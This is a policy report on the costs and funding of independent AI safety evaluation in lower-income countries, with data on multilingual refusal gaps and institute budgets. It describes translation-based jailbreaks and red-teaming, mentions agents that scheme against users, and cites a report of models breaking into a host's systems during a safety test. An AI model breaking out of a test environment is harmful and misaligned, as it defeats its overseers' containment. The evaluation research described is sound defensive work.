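# Funding independent AI evaluation capacity in lower-income countries

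## Why countries that import AI models need to test them

AI evaluation means testing an AI model, or a product built on one, to find out what it can do, how it fails and what harm it may cause. The companies that build the models do much of this testing themselves, and most of those companies are in the United States and China. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35 and the rest of the world produced 13, according to the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. Other countries mostly import their models. A health ministry in Malawi that offers patients a chatbot will probably rely on a model that a foreign company trained, largely on text in other languages, and tested for the harms its own staff thought of.

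Lower-income countries are those in the World Bank's low-income and middle-income groups, from Malawi to Brazil. An evaluation is independent if neither the developer nor anyone supplying money, compute or access can control how it is designed, carried out or published. Most lower-income countries have little independent evaluation, and whether it stays independent depends partly on who pays for it.

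### Models, systems and access

A model is a trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers (the weights), that turns an input into an output. A deployed system includes the model, the deployer's instructions to it, the documents it draws on, the filters around it, any tools it can operate and its users. The same model can be used in a homework helper and a loan-screening service and fail differently in each. The panel holds that evaluators must evaluate the whole deployed system, which is also the practical place for an importing country to start. Its regulators have little say over how a company in California trains a model, but the clinic or bank that deploys it is usually in their own country.

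How much an evaluator can learn about a model depends on their access to it. With query-only access, an evaluator sends prompts through an app or a paid programming interface and reads the responses. This is enough to count refusals, catch factual errors in Hausa, or compare the answers that two otherwise identical job applicants receive, but it doesn't show why the model answered as it did. The provider can also retire the model halfway through a study. While Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) were working on *TukaBench*, a safety test in seven African languages, the provider withdrew Grok-3 and Grok-4, so the results for both models end at that point.

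When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download it. Evaluators can then run the model on their own machines, keep a fixed copy, repeat the same test a year later and keep the questions from the developer. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, but so can anyone else. The panel warns that once developers have released the weights, they cannot monitor how people use the model or intervene when people misuse it.

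Some tests measure a model's internal activity. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), for example, measures the internal signal associated with refusing a request. In most combinations of language and model, harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili produced less than 10% of the signal that English ones did. The models seemed to encode what the prompt was about without connecting it to whatever produces a refusal. An evaluator who could only send prompts would see the bad answer but have to guess at the cause. Anyone with the skills and hardware can run such a test on a model with open weights, but testing a closed model this way requires the developer's consent. The panel expects outside checks of this kind only if developers give trusted organisations deeper access.

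### What the money would buy

A national programme would pay for a permanent testing institute, red-teaming and incident monitoring. The institute, often called an AI safety institute, is a public body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. It produces test sets that others can rerun, scores for particular models and systems, and reports that a regulator or procurement office can use.

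Red-teaming means trying to make a system behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. It yields specific prompts that break the system and sometimes a kind of harm that nobody had listed. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that automated attackers find more failures than human ones, faster and more cheaply, as long as the list of harms is fixed in advance. But searching that list more thoroughly does not reveal that a harm is missing from it, and noticing the gap usually takes someone who knows the place where the harm occurs. Gaikwad says the argument for local evaluators would fail if an automated attacker working only from an English-centred list found local harms as often as local evaluators do. Models are improving fast enough that somebody should rerun that comparison every year.

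Incident monitoring means collecting, checking and analysing reports of harm caused by AI systems in use. The institute can use these reports to decide what to test next. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each keep a database of AI incidents. Gaikwad points out that such databases draw mostly on English-language news. English-language newspapers may never report a fraud against Wolof speakers in rural Senegal, in which case no developer patches the model against it.

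### Why a result from abroad may not carry over

Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, were calibrated mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020, after decades of clinical use, Sjoding and colleagues reported that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Gaikwad uses the case to illustrate a limit of AI tests, because the calibration was sound for the people in the sample but did not show how well the device worked for anyone else.

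An AI test can miss errors that affect people whose language it doesn't cover. The panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", errors that no test in English would catch.

Local kinds of fraud and discrimination are harder to spot from outside, because translating an existing test does not add questions about them. A model could pass a bias test that covers only race and sex, for example, and still use surnames to sort Indian job applicants by caste. Scams in East Africa may run through mobile-money platforms in local languages, and safeguards designed elsewhere may not suit them. In Nigeria, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, set out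 to build a test of 400 harmful prompts. They adapted 172 from four existing English-language sets and wrote the other 228 to cover missing topics, such as political rumours on WhatsApp and stereotypes about Nigerian ethnic groups. Local content also matters apart from language. The models tested by Akinode and colleagues refused harmful requests least often when the requests were moved into African settings as well as African languages.

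After a model arrives, local companies write their own instructions for it, add a translation step or fine-tune it, and each change can undo something the developer tested. Even fine-tuning for safety has side effects. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for African languages on examples of requests and proper responses. Its score for telling safe English prompts from unsafe ones rose from 41.8% to 82.0%, but it got worse at naming the type of harm. A firm that fine-tunes a model to sell insurance will not be looking for such effects, and the developer's published results describe the model as it was before the firm changed it.

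### How large the language gap is

The best-known result on this subject is from 2023, when Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, which have little machine-readable text for training, and sent them to GPT-4. The rate at which the prompts got past its safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. That result describes a model that is now several generations old.

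*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing gap between English and other languages. Even well-resourced languages other than English received minimal attention. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 safety test sets and described the tools in use as still largely designed for English-dominant settings.

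Better measurements come from Akinode and colleagues (2026), who wrote 986 prompts for each language and sorted the answers into refusals, harmful answers and "deflections", the off-target replies a model tends to give when it has not understood the prompt. GPT-5.2 refused 90.7% of the time in English and 83.1% in the African languages, and its harmful answers rose from 5.8% to 9.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals fell from 81.0% to 43.4%, and its harmful answers rose from 13.9% to 32.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's harmful answers barely changed (2.1% and 2.4%), but its deflections doubled to 44.0%. Grok-4 gave fewer harmful answers in the African languages (9.0%) than in English (23.1%). The differences between languages vary so much by model that a ministry has no standard adjustment it could apply to an English score.

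Azime and colleagues tested somewhat newer models in ten African languages. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the prompts safe or unsafe and corrected the machine translations. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then graded the answers from 0 to 100 on how they handled the risk and on the quality of the language.

| Model | Safety: African languages | Safety: English | Language quality: African languages | Language quality: English |
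|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The top row calls for some caution because the grader and the model it graded belong to the same family. Akinode and colleagues also found that automated graders agree less with human graders in lower-resource languages. Still, the choice of grader probably doesn't explain a spread this wide. The best closed model has nearly eliminated the gap, but the three open-weight models at the bottom of the table have not, and these are the ones a local developer can download, adapt and run without paying a foreign company for every query.

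The language columns also matter because a model that cannot write Yoruba may produce gibberish when asked for something dangerous, and a careless test will count the gibberish as a refusal. Anyanwu and colleagues had native speakers score 2,160 answers from six older models, in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, for both comprehension and harm. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer in Yoruba, with harmful answers to 11% of prompts against 34% in English, but the annotators judged that it had understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts. They judged that GPT-4o mini had understood 72% of the Yoruba prompts, and its refusals fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba while its harmful answers rose from 18% to 41%. However, they credited it with understanding only half the English prompts, which suggests that refusals distorted the comprehension scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly everything in all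 three languages and gave slightly fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English, so competence in a language does not necessarily make a model less safe.

In a small experiment, Gaikwad put 75 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (about 9%) in the other languages. Gaikwad considers the gap between this and the 79% reported in 2023 consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. That may be right, but the two studies used different models and prompts. In Yoruba at least, the low figure could also partly reflect the model's failure to understand the prompts, and no Yoruba speaker checked the answers.

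There is less evidence from outside Africa, but it supports the same conclusion. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages and found that the safety verdicts agreed across languages in only 12.8% of cases. Some of the disagreement came from models refusing harmless requests. This is also a failure, because a farmer who asks about pesticide and is refused gets no help from the tool.

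### Where the expertise is

The UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on AI governance (United Nations, 2026). According to the report, computing power, evaluation expertise and language data are concentrated in the places that build AI, and most UN member states depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt. The panel adds that many advanced economies also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The problem is worse for poorer countries because the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China holds 15% and all other countries share the remaining 10%.

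Developers largely design the methods used to evaluate them, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. UN News (2026) highlights this in its account of the report, along with the panel's call for stronger independent evaluation. The panel lists possible remedies, including national and regional AI safety institutes and secondments of technical staff to regulators, but recommends none of them because its mandate is to inform policy, not prescribe it.

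In November the panel published a follow-up brief on capacity-building. According to the summary in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, countries can build AI capacity without developing frontier models (the most capable ones), and test sets made with native speakers let them see how imported systems perform in their own languages. Such testing is a much more modest goal than inspecting the internals of the newest model.

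### Whether testing deserves the money

A finance minister might accept these arguments and still spend the money elsewhere. The *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) records that participants at a February 2026 meeting on AI diplomacy strongly emphasized financing, skills, data and access to computing power. There is a reasonable case for putting these first. People with no internet connection, device or training get nothing from a safe chatbot. AI also has documented benefits already, such as the screening of more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of preventable blindness. And if the best models are closing the language gap anyway, a poor country could wait and let richer ones pay for the testing.

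But access to an AI tool is worth having only if the tool works, and somebody has to check that it does. The Indian programme succeeded alongside an existing care network that made sure patients got follow-up treatment. More generally, the panel finds measurable benefits from AI in health where referral, clinical capacity and reliable translation were already in place. Local testers can check whether a deployed system has these before the ministry buys the next one. A translation tool that turns "antibiotics" into "insecticides" is worse than no tool, however many people can use it. Waiting for better models would not remove the need for testing, because the local bank may be running a small open model that nobody abroad is testing in Amharic.

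This reply is strong for medicine, credit, policing and other uses where an error does real damage. It is a much weaker argument for a large institute that examines frontier models, which a small country could reasonably leave to others or share through joint tests. Testing and skills also do not always compete for the same money, because native speakers who write and score a test set learn how to evaluate AI. A first look can take very little time and equipment. Gaikwad's whole experiment ran on a laptop in about two hours, though it lacked the human checking that would have made it reliable.

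A more awkward objection is that a test changes nothing unless someone acts on it. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) lists the conditions that audit methods tend to depend on, including a regulator with the power and staff to read the report and act on it, and says that poorer countries mostly cannot count on them. Where no such regulator exists, the first tests should probably be done for whoever is about to sign a contract, because a buyer can turn down a product without an AI law. A health ministry, for example, could reject a chatbot after learning that it fails in Chichewa.

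## What an evaluation programme costs

A health ministry that wants to test one chatbot in Chichewa before buying it needs a few native speakers, a laptop and perhaps $500 for queries. Repeating such tests in several languages as companies release new models requires permanent staff. When each test is a single question and answer, staff pay is most of the cost. Running tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, can cost more than the staff.

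### The main items

| Item | When the bill comes | What several countries could share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Every year | Specialists in test methods, but not the people who advise each country's regulators |
| Use of closed models | Each model release | Results for the model itself, but not for products built on it locally |
| Computing for open-weight models | Each release or local modification | The machines |
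| Human annotation (native speakers judging answers) | Each release | Work in languages that cross borders, such as Swahili |
| Test-set construction | Once, then partial replacement | Code, templates and types of question |
| Security | At set-up, then yearly upkeep | An isolated testing laboratory |
| Overhead (office, accounts, internet) | Every year | Little |

Building a test set is mostly human work. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Dias describes how evaluators in India adapted an English test of bias. Before they could run an experiment, they went through the question templates by hand, employed annotators to judge whether each one made sense in India, translated the set into seven Indian languages, had human translators check the results and devised new scoring measures. Model fees during development are usually a smaller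 expense, but not a trivial one. *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of how well models judge scientific ideas, cost $11,364 in model fees to develop.

Later tests cost less because teams can reuse materials from earlier ones. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes thirteen assessments of deployed systems in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia-Pacific, which produced templates, question sets and worked examples for the next team. But a published test set becomes less reliable over time, because developers can train their models on the questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its main index of model ability on private questions or withheld answers. An institute would also have to keep some questions secret and replace those that leak, so it would pay part of the construction cost again every year.

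### A worked example

Suppose an institute writes 2,000 prompts in three languages, sends each one five times to each of six models, and repeats the exercise every quarter. It sends each prompt five times because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

2,000 prompts × 3 languages × 6 models × 5 repeats × 4 rounds = 720,000 runs

Companies measure the use of their models in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 1,500 tokens per run, the year's total is 1.08 billion tokens, which cost $10,800 at a flat price of $10 per million.

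Companies charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) lists the open-weight model Qwen-397B at $0.60 and $3.60. If the institute tests two models at each of these three price levels, and each run reads 500 tokens and writes 1,000, it pays about $14,100. Using an automated grader at Sol's price that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200 for every answer adds $4,300.

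The true cost could be much higher, because many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and companies bill for it as output. At 5,000 output tokens per run, the cost rises from $14,100 to about $65,600. Languages such as Amharic also usually take more tokens per word than English.

Human checkers then read 5% of the answers, or 36,000. If two native speakers each spend three minutes on each answer, that is 3,600 hours of work, or about two full-time jobs. Pay varies too much between countries to use a standard rate, so the hourly rate and salaries below are assumptions, which a ministry should replace with its own figures.

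| Item | Annual cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Four staff: a director at $40,000, two engineers at $30,000 each, a language coordinator at $20,000 | $120,000 | 60% |
| Human checking: 3,600 hours at $8 | $28,800 | 14% |
| Model use | $14,100 | 7% |
| Automated grading | $4,300 | 2% |
| Overhead: 20% of the above | $33,400 | 17% |
| **Total** | **$200,600** | |

The first year also includes building the test set, which takes about 2,170 hours and costs $17,300. This allows 20 minutes to write each prompt, 15 minutes to adapt it to each of the other two languages, and five minutes for a second speaker to check each version.

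Salaries remain the largest cost even if pay is half the assumed level or long reasoning raises the cost of model use to $65,600. If both happen, model use costs more than salaries.

Using fewer prompts would save little money here and could seriously weaken the test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the site of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, reports that researchers found they could cut the computing for HELM, a large Stanford test of language models, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. But a safety tester is often looking for rare failures, not a ranking. A failure that affects one prompt in 1,000 will turn up about twice in 2,000 prompts and probably not at all in 20.

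### Computing for open-weight models

An institute that runs open-weight models on its own machines needs GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. Dias estimates that evaluating medium to large models takes at least four to eight GPUs with 40 to 80 gigabytes of memory each, and that very large models may need dozens of GPUs and hundreds of ordinary processors.

That estimate rests on MLPerf, which Dias treats as a standard framework for evaluating models. The results Dias cites come from MLPerf Training, which measures how fast a set of machines can train a model to a fixed level of quality. A government could use it to choose between computers, but it does not measure whether a model gives dangerous medical advice. It is also a poor guide to the hardware needed to test for that, because training a model takes far more memory than running one.

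A model stored in the usual 16-bit format takes up two bytes of memory per parameter (or weight). Gemma 4 31B, one of the open-weight models that Azime and colleagues tested in African languages, has 31 billion parameters and needs about 62 GB, so it fits on a single 80 GB GPU. Training it by common methods would take roughly 500 GB. Qwen-397B needs about 800 GB, or about 200 GB if compressed to four bits per parameter, which can change its answers slightly. Four to eight GPUs is therefore a sensible figure for large open-weight models, but more than is needed for the small ones that local companies are most likely to adapt.

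Renting GPUs is cheap if the institute shuts them down between tests. Hugging Face prices the H100, a high-end GPU, at $2.50 an hour, so a machine with eight of them costs $20 an hour. In the worked example, the two open-weight models produce 240 million output tokens a year. If the machine generates 2,000 tokens a second by handling many prompts at once, it finishes the year's work in about 33 hours, for $670. By contrast, Dias reports that Google's most powerful GPU option costs about $64,000 a month, or $768,000 a year. An institute that tests four times a year has no reason to pay for idle time, but it may have to own a machine if the law requires health records to stay in the country.

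### Why agents cost more

An agent works in steps, such as opening a file, running a command and checking the result, and at each step it normally sends the model the whole history so far. If every step adds 500 tokens, the model reads 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000 tokens over a 20-step task. Measured use was similar in *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test of agents that help with everyday tasks, where the average run took 20 turns and used about 100,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. That is a hundred times as many as a run in the worked example. Harder tasks use far more, and agents preparing neuroscience data for reuse in *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) typically needed between 5 and 25 million tokens per task.

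The table below includes Hugging Face's figures for the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs agents under standard conditions on nine tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The costs collected in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) are for one pass through five tests, mainly of software engineering, by three leading models. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the cost per task of running Anthropic's strongest public model at its highest setting on the Artificial Analysis index, which includes long coding and research tasks.

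| Source | Sample | Cost per agent run |
|---|---|---|
| *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | 432 configurations, five runs each | $0.11 to $0.42 on average |
| *Risky-Bench* | About 7,000 runs, seven models | $0.21 |
| HAL, from Hugging Face | 21,730 runs, nine models | $1.84 |
| Shi and colleagues | 1,736 tasks, three models | $1.58 to $3.28 |
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.2, highest setting | $26.54 |

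The *Risky-Bench* figure is probably too low. It is based on a reported total of $1,500, but the prices and token counts listed with it give a total of about $2,400, or $0.35 a run.

Adding a modest set of 200 agent tasks to the worked example, with the same languages, models, repeats and rounds, would require 72,000 more runs. These would cost about $132,500 at HAL's average cost per run, more than the four salaries. They would cost between $7,700 and $30,500 at the lowest and highest averages in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, and $1.9 million at the Fable 5.2 rate.

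Costs vary so widely that the choice of what to test matters more than any discount. The software around the model also affects the cost. Hugging Face cites a comparison in which agent set-ups differed 33-fold in cost on identical tasks. On a web-browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42%. An institute advising a bank or clinic should test the agent that the bank or clinic plans to use, which will rarely use the most expensive model at its highest setting.

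GPT-6.2 Sol performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index at about 15% of the cost per task, but such price drops are of limited help to an institute that always tests the strongest new model, because it will keep paying that model's price. Discounts on repeated text are more useful, because agents resend the same history at each step. Running the index on Fable 5.2 took 28.3 billion input tokens, which would cost about $226,000 at full price, but Anthropic takes 98% off the price of text that its servers have stored from an earlier step. An evaluator who buys access through a reseller should check that the discount still applies.

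Running each task only once saves money but can make an agent look more reliable than it is. On one customer-service test, an agent succeeded 60% of the time on a single try but only 25% of the time when it had to succeed on all eight tries. HAL's $40,000 paid for one run of each task, and Hugging Face calculates that eight would cost about $320,000. Software from Shi and colleagues can save some of this money by monitoring the agent and stopping the run once success or failure looks certain. It removed 13% to 26% of the steps and changed the agents' success rates by only one or two percentage points on average. The method is riskier for safety tests, because stopping early could miss something harmful that an agent does near the end of an otherwise competent run.

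Testing agents also requires a secure environment. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. An institute that tests agents with hacking skills needs isolated machines and someone to monitor them. It may also have to buy test material. The head of the evaluation firm EquiStamp told Axios that one undisclosed software vulnerability, of the kind needed for harder hacking tests, can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At that price, two could use up the whole worked budget.

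### What existing institutes spend

Published comparisons of AI safety institute budgets tend to mix annual budgets with set-up grants and multi-year totals. Dias lists 2025 allocations of $82 million for the US institute, $65 million for the UK, $51 million for the EU and $36.5 million for Canada, and initial allocations of roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. The US figure comes from a budget request, so the agency may not have received that amount. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, an overview of the institutes as of 2024 by the European think tank CFG, lists $10 million for the US institute for 2024/25.

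CFG also reports that Canada set aside C$50 million over five years. That is roughly $36.5 million, so Dias appears to have counted the five-year total as one year's funding. The $51 million for the EU likewise looks like a conversion of the €46.5 million that CFG describes as set-up funding.

The official British figures are higher than the one Dias gives. The science ministry, DSIT, allocated £66 million to the UK's AI Security Institute for 2025/26. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million without stating over how many years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to $161 million, and the British dollar figures below use the same exchange rate.

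| Institute | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million ($89 million) | One year, 2025/26 | DSIT |
| UK AI Security Institute, additional | £120 million ($161 million) | Not stated | HM Treasury |
| US institute | $10 million | One year, 2024/25 | CFG |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million (about $7 million a year) | Five years from 2024 | CFG |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million (about $51 million) | Set-up | CFG |
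| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million ($37 million) | Set-up, 2022 | CFG |

Only the British figures come from official documents, and the others may have changed since 2024. Not all of the money pays for testing. The EU AI Office is also a regulator, and the AI Security Institute lists more than £15 million in research grants among its activities.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that the new institutes have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff. If a few dozen means 36, that is about $280,000 per employee, compared with $50,000 in the worked example. Salaries in rich countries probably explain much of the difference, along with grants and the heavy computing that frontier models require. A finance ministry in Accra or Dhaka should start from its own pay scales and a list of the tests it wants, because scaling down the British budget would give a misleading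 estimate.

### Three illustrative budgets

The budgets below extend the worked example to institutions of three sizes. They are planning figures based on assumed pay, and each could easily be a third too high or too low for a particular country.

| Annual cost | Small national unit | Full national institute | Regional institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $120,000 (4 people) | $1.2 million (30 people) | $4.5 million (60 people) |
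| Annotation and test sets | $40,000 | $350,000 | $1.0 million |
| Model use | $35,000 | $550,000 | $1.6 million |
| Rented computing | $5,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Security | $8,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Overhead, about 20% | $42,000 | $500,000 | $1.7 million |
| **Annual total** | **$250,000** | **$3 million** | **$10 million** |
| Set-up, paid once | $50,000 | $600,000 | $2 million |

The small unit could run the worked example, replace about two-thirds of its test set each year, and afford about 9,000 agent runs at HAL's average price. It would mostly test products that public bodies are about to buy. The national institute could maintain three test sets in each of seven languages, run four sets of agent tests of the size described above, and run an eight-GPU machine all year at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The regional institute could cover about twenty languages and run twelve sets of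 agent tests.

Average pay rises from $30,000 in the small unit to $40,000 in the national institute and $75,000 in the regional one, because the larger bodies need specialists who could find work abroad. Dias describes the loss of skilled staff to richer countries as a persistent problem. The figure in the set-up row is an assumed fifth of a year's budget for recruitment, equipment and the first test sets. None of the budgets includes a system for collecting incident reports, and the regional budget leaves out any savings its member countries would make at home by sharing the work.

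The small unit costs little, but it has only two engineers, and if one leaves for a better-paid job, the next quarterly round may not happen.

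## Who pays for evaluation now, and what funders could require

A small testing unit would cost $250,000 a year, less than some single grants for AI projects. Governments, aid agencies, foundations and AI companies have announced far larger sums for AI in lower-income countries, but most of the money goes to computing, data, training and products.

### National budgets

Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, less than 0.5% of that, or at most about $21 million, goes to oversight and governance, and testing gets only part of this share. India approved about $1.25 billion for its national AI mission. Dias lists initial allocations for AI safety institutes of $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, each about 0.16% of the national total.

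These shares are tiny, but $2 million would run a small unit for eight years. The institutes' choice of tests may therefore matter as much as their budgets. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the new institutes study the dangers of frontier models, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and have no mandate to examine systems already in use. They count eleven members in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Kenya the only lower-income country. They don't say how much Kenya spends on testing.

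Plans for new funding also tend to leave out testing. In *Financing the AI Triad*, Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to finance AI in low-income and lower-middle-income countries through data, algorithms and computing power. They call talent and governance essential but leave both out of the framework, so a government that followed it would have to budget for testing separately. They also describe a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that leaders proposed in Kigali in April 2025. Its purposes include governance, but it does not yet provide money to anyone.

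### Development agencies and banks

Aid money paid for much of the testing that Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned a hospital audit in Brazil. During the pandemic it also had their organisation, Eticas, screen AI projects seeking emergency funds, and it later kept the screening method for its own use. The German development agency GIZ supported their thirteen assessments in Africa and Asia-Pacific. In each case an official made a one-time decision to pay for a check, and no rule required later officials to do the same.

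The World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, which sets safeguards for projects the Bank finances, does not mention AI. Fewer than a third of AI-related calls in European Union research funding over two decades referred to trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development comes to $350 million to $600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions. They do not explain how they reached the estimate, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude. To their knowledge, none of these dozen or so institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition.

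### Foundations

Current AI, a nonprofit launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, wants to build free public alternatives to commercial AI. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* puts the nonprofit's commitments at more than $400 million, including €100 million from the French government, with a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI's first grants totalled $3.2 million, less than 1% of those commitments, and went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools for Indigenous communities, and tools for auditing AI systems. The amount for the audit tools is unstated.

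Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, has pledged $500 million over five years. In its first round, it gave ten organisations $500,000 each and put $3 million into community discussions of AI in libraries. The recipients do policy research, journalism, advocacy and education, and none of the grant descriptions mentions testing a deployed system. One grant went to the Partnership on AI, which published Dias's brief, so some of this money may support evaluation indirectly. Humanity AI (2026) opened its next call, for $10 million, only to nonprofits based in the United States, so a group in Nairobi could not apply.

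The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation committed $75.8 million in 2025. One 2026 grant listed in the foundation's *Our Grants* gives $400,000 to Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, to measure how accurately language models describe current events. Another pays for building AI supply-chain tools into national health systems in East Africa. The budget for a project like this could include an independent test of the tools.

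Some funders pay for evaluation directly. The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* lists AI evaluation and auditing research among the work it supports. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, describes three grants for evaluation infrastructure, including a public dashboard of test results, meant to help governments deal with frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes projects on detecting biological threats and AI agents that scheme against their users. This work is useful, but a ministry in Lilongwe could not use it to find out whether its chatbot understands Chichewa.

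Two calls for proposals in 2026 could in principle have paid for local testing. Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker, offered $10 million to $30 million for health and economic projects anywhere in the world, with grants of up to $10 million, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026). The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, and named independent evaluation as one of their possible roles. Most of its grants were to be between $100,000, which would fund a national unit for less than five months, and $2 million, which would fund one for eight years. Both deadlines have passed, and an institute can't hire permanent staff without knowing whether there will be another call.

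### Company money and the Gates Foundation partnership

In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation committed $200 million over four years in grants, free use of Anthropic's Claude models and technical support. The largest part will go to health in low- and middle-income countries. Other parts will go to learning apps for sub-Saharan Africa and India, and to versions of Claude's tools for small farmers. The partners promise benchmarks (standard tests) for health care, education and agriculture, and plan to release some of them publicly. Their announcement gives no sum for evaluation and no breakdown of the $200 million into grants, free Claude use and technical support.

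Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the ambition but worry that many public services will come to depend on one company's model, evaluated on that company's own benchmarks, and that subsidised access will eventually end. The concern about benchmarks is fair, because an evaluation is not independent when the vendor writes the test for its own product. A public benchmark still has some value, because a ministry can run it on a competitor's model. One percent of the partnership's money, $500,000 a year, would pay for two small national units that could run such tests.

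The deal is four times the size of OpenAI's $50 million deal with the Gates Foundation in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million*. Velasco and colleagues list larger investments by Microsoft, of $300 million in South Africa and $1.7 billion in Indonesia, and a smaller commitment of $37 million from Google to support AI across Africa.

Much more funding could follow. Vota (2026), in *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?*, projects that three new foundations built on AI wealth would give away about $17 billion a year if they paid out 5% of their assets. But early giving has focused on the foundations' home country. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits, all in the United States.

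### Fewer than twenty audits in a decade

Galdon Clavell and Magaard's paper, which the Eticas Foundation published in July 2026, covers Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They define an audit as a structured, independent study of a particular system that is in use or close to it. The study must examine the training data, the model's behaviour or its effects, and document the findings. They looked for second-party audits, which a funder or user of the system commissions, and third-party audits, which outsiders carry out. They left out journalism, advocacy and reports on whether a country is ready for AI.

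They counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years, or roughly ten to fifteen by the strictest definition. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. In Argentina, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed a system that predicted teenage pregnancy in the province of Salta and found contaminated training data. Court-ordered experts in Buenos Aires discovered that police had used a facial recognition system meant for finding fugitives to search for more than 15,000 people not on the fugitive list, and a judge declared the system unconstitutional. Three academic audits in India tested commercial face and speech recognition. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, but was refused access and published its method instead.

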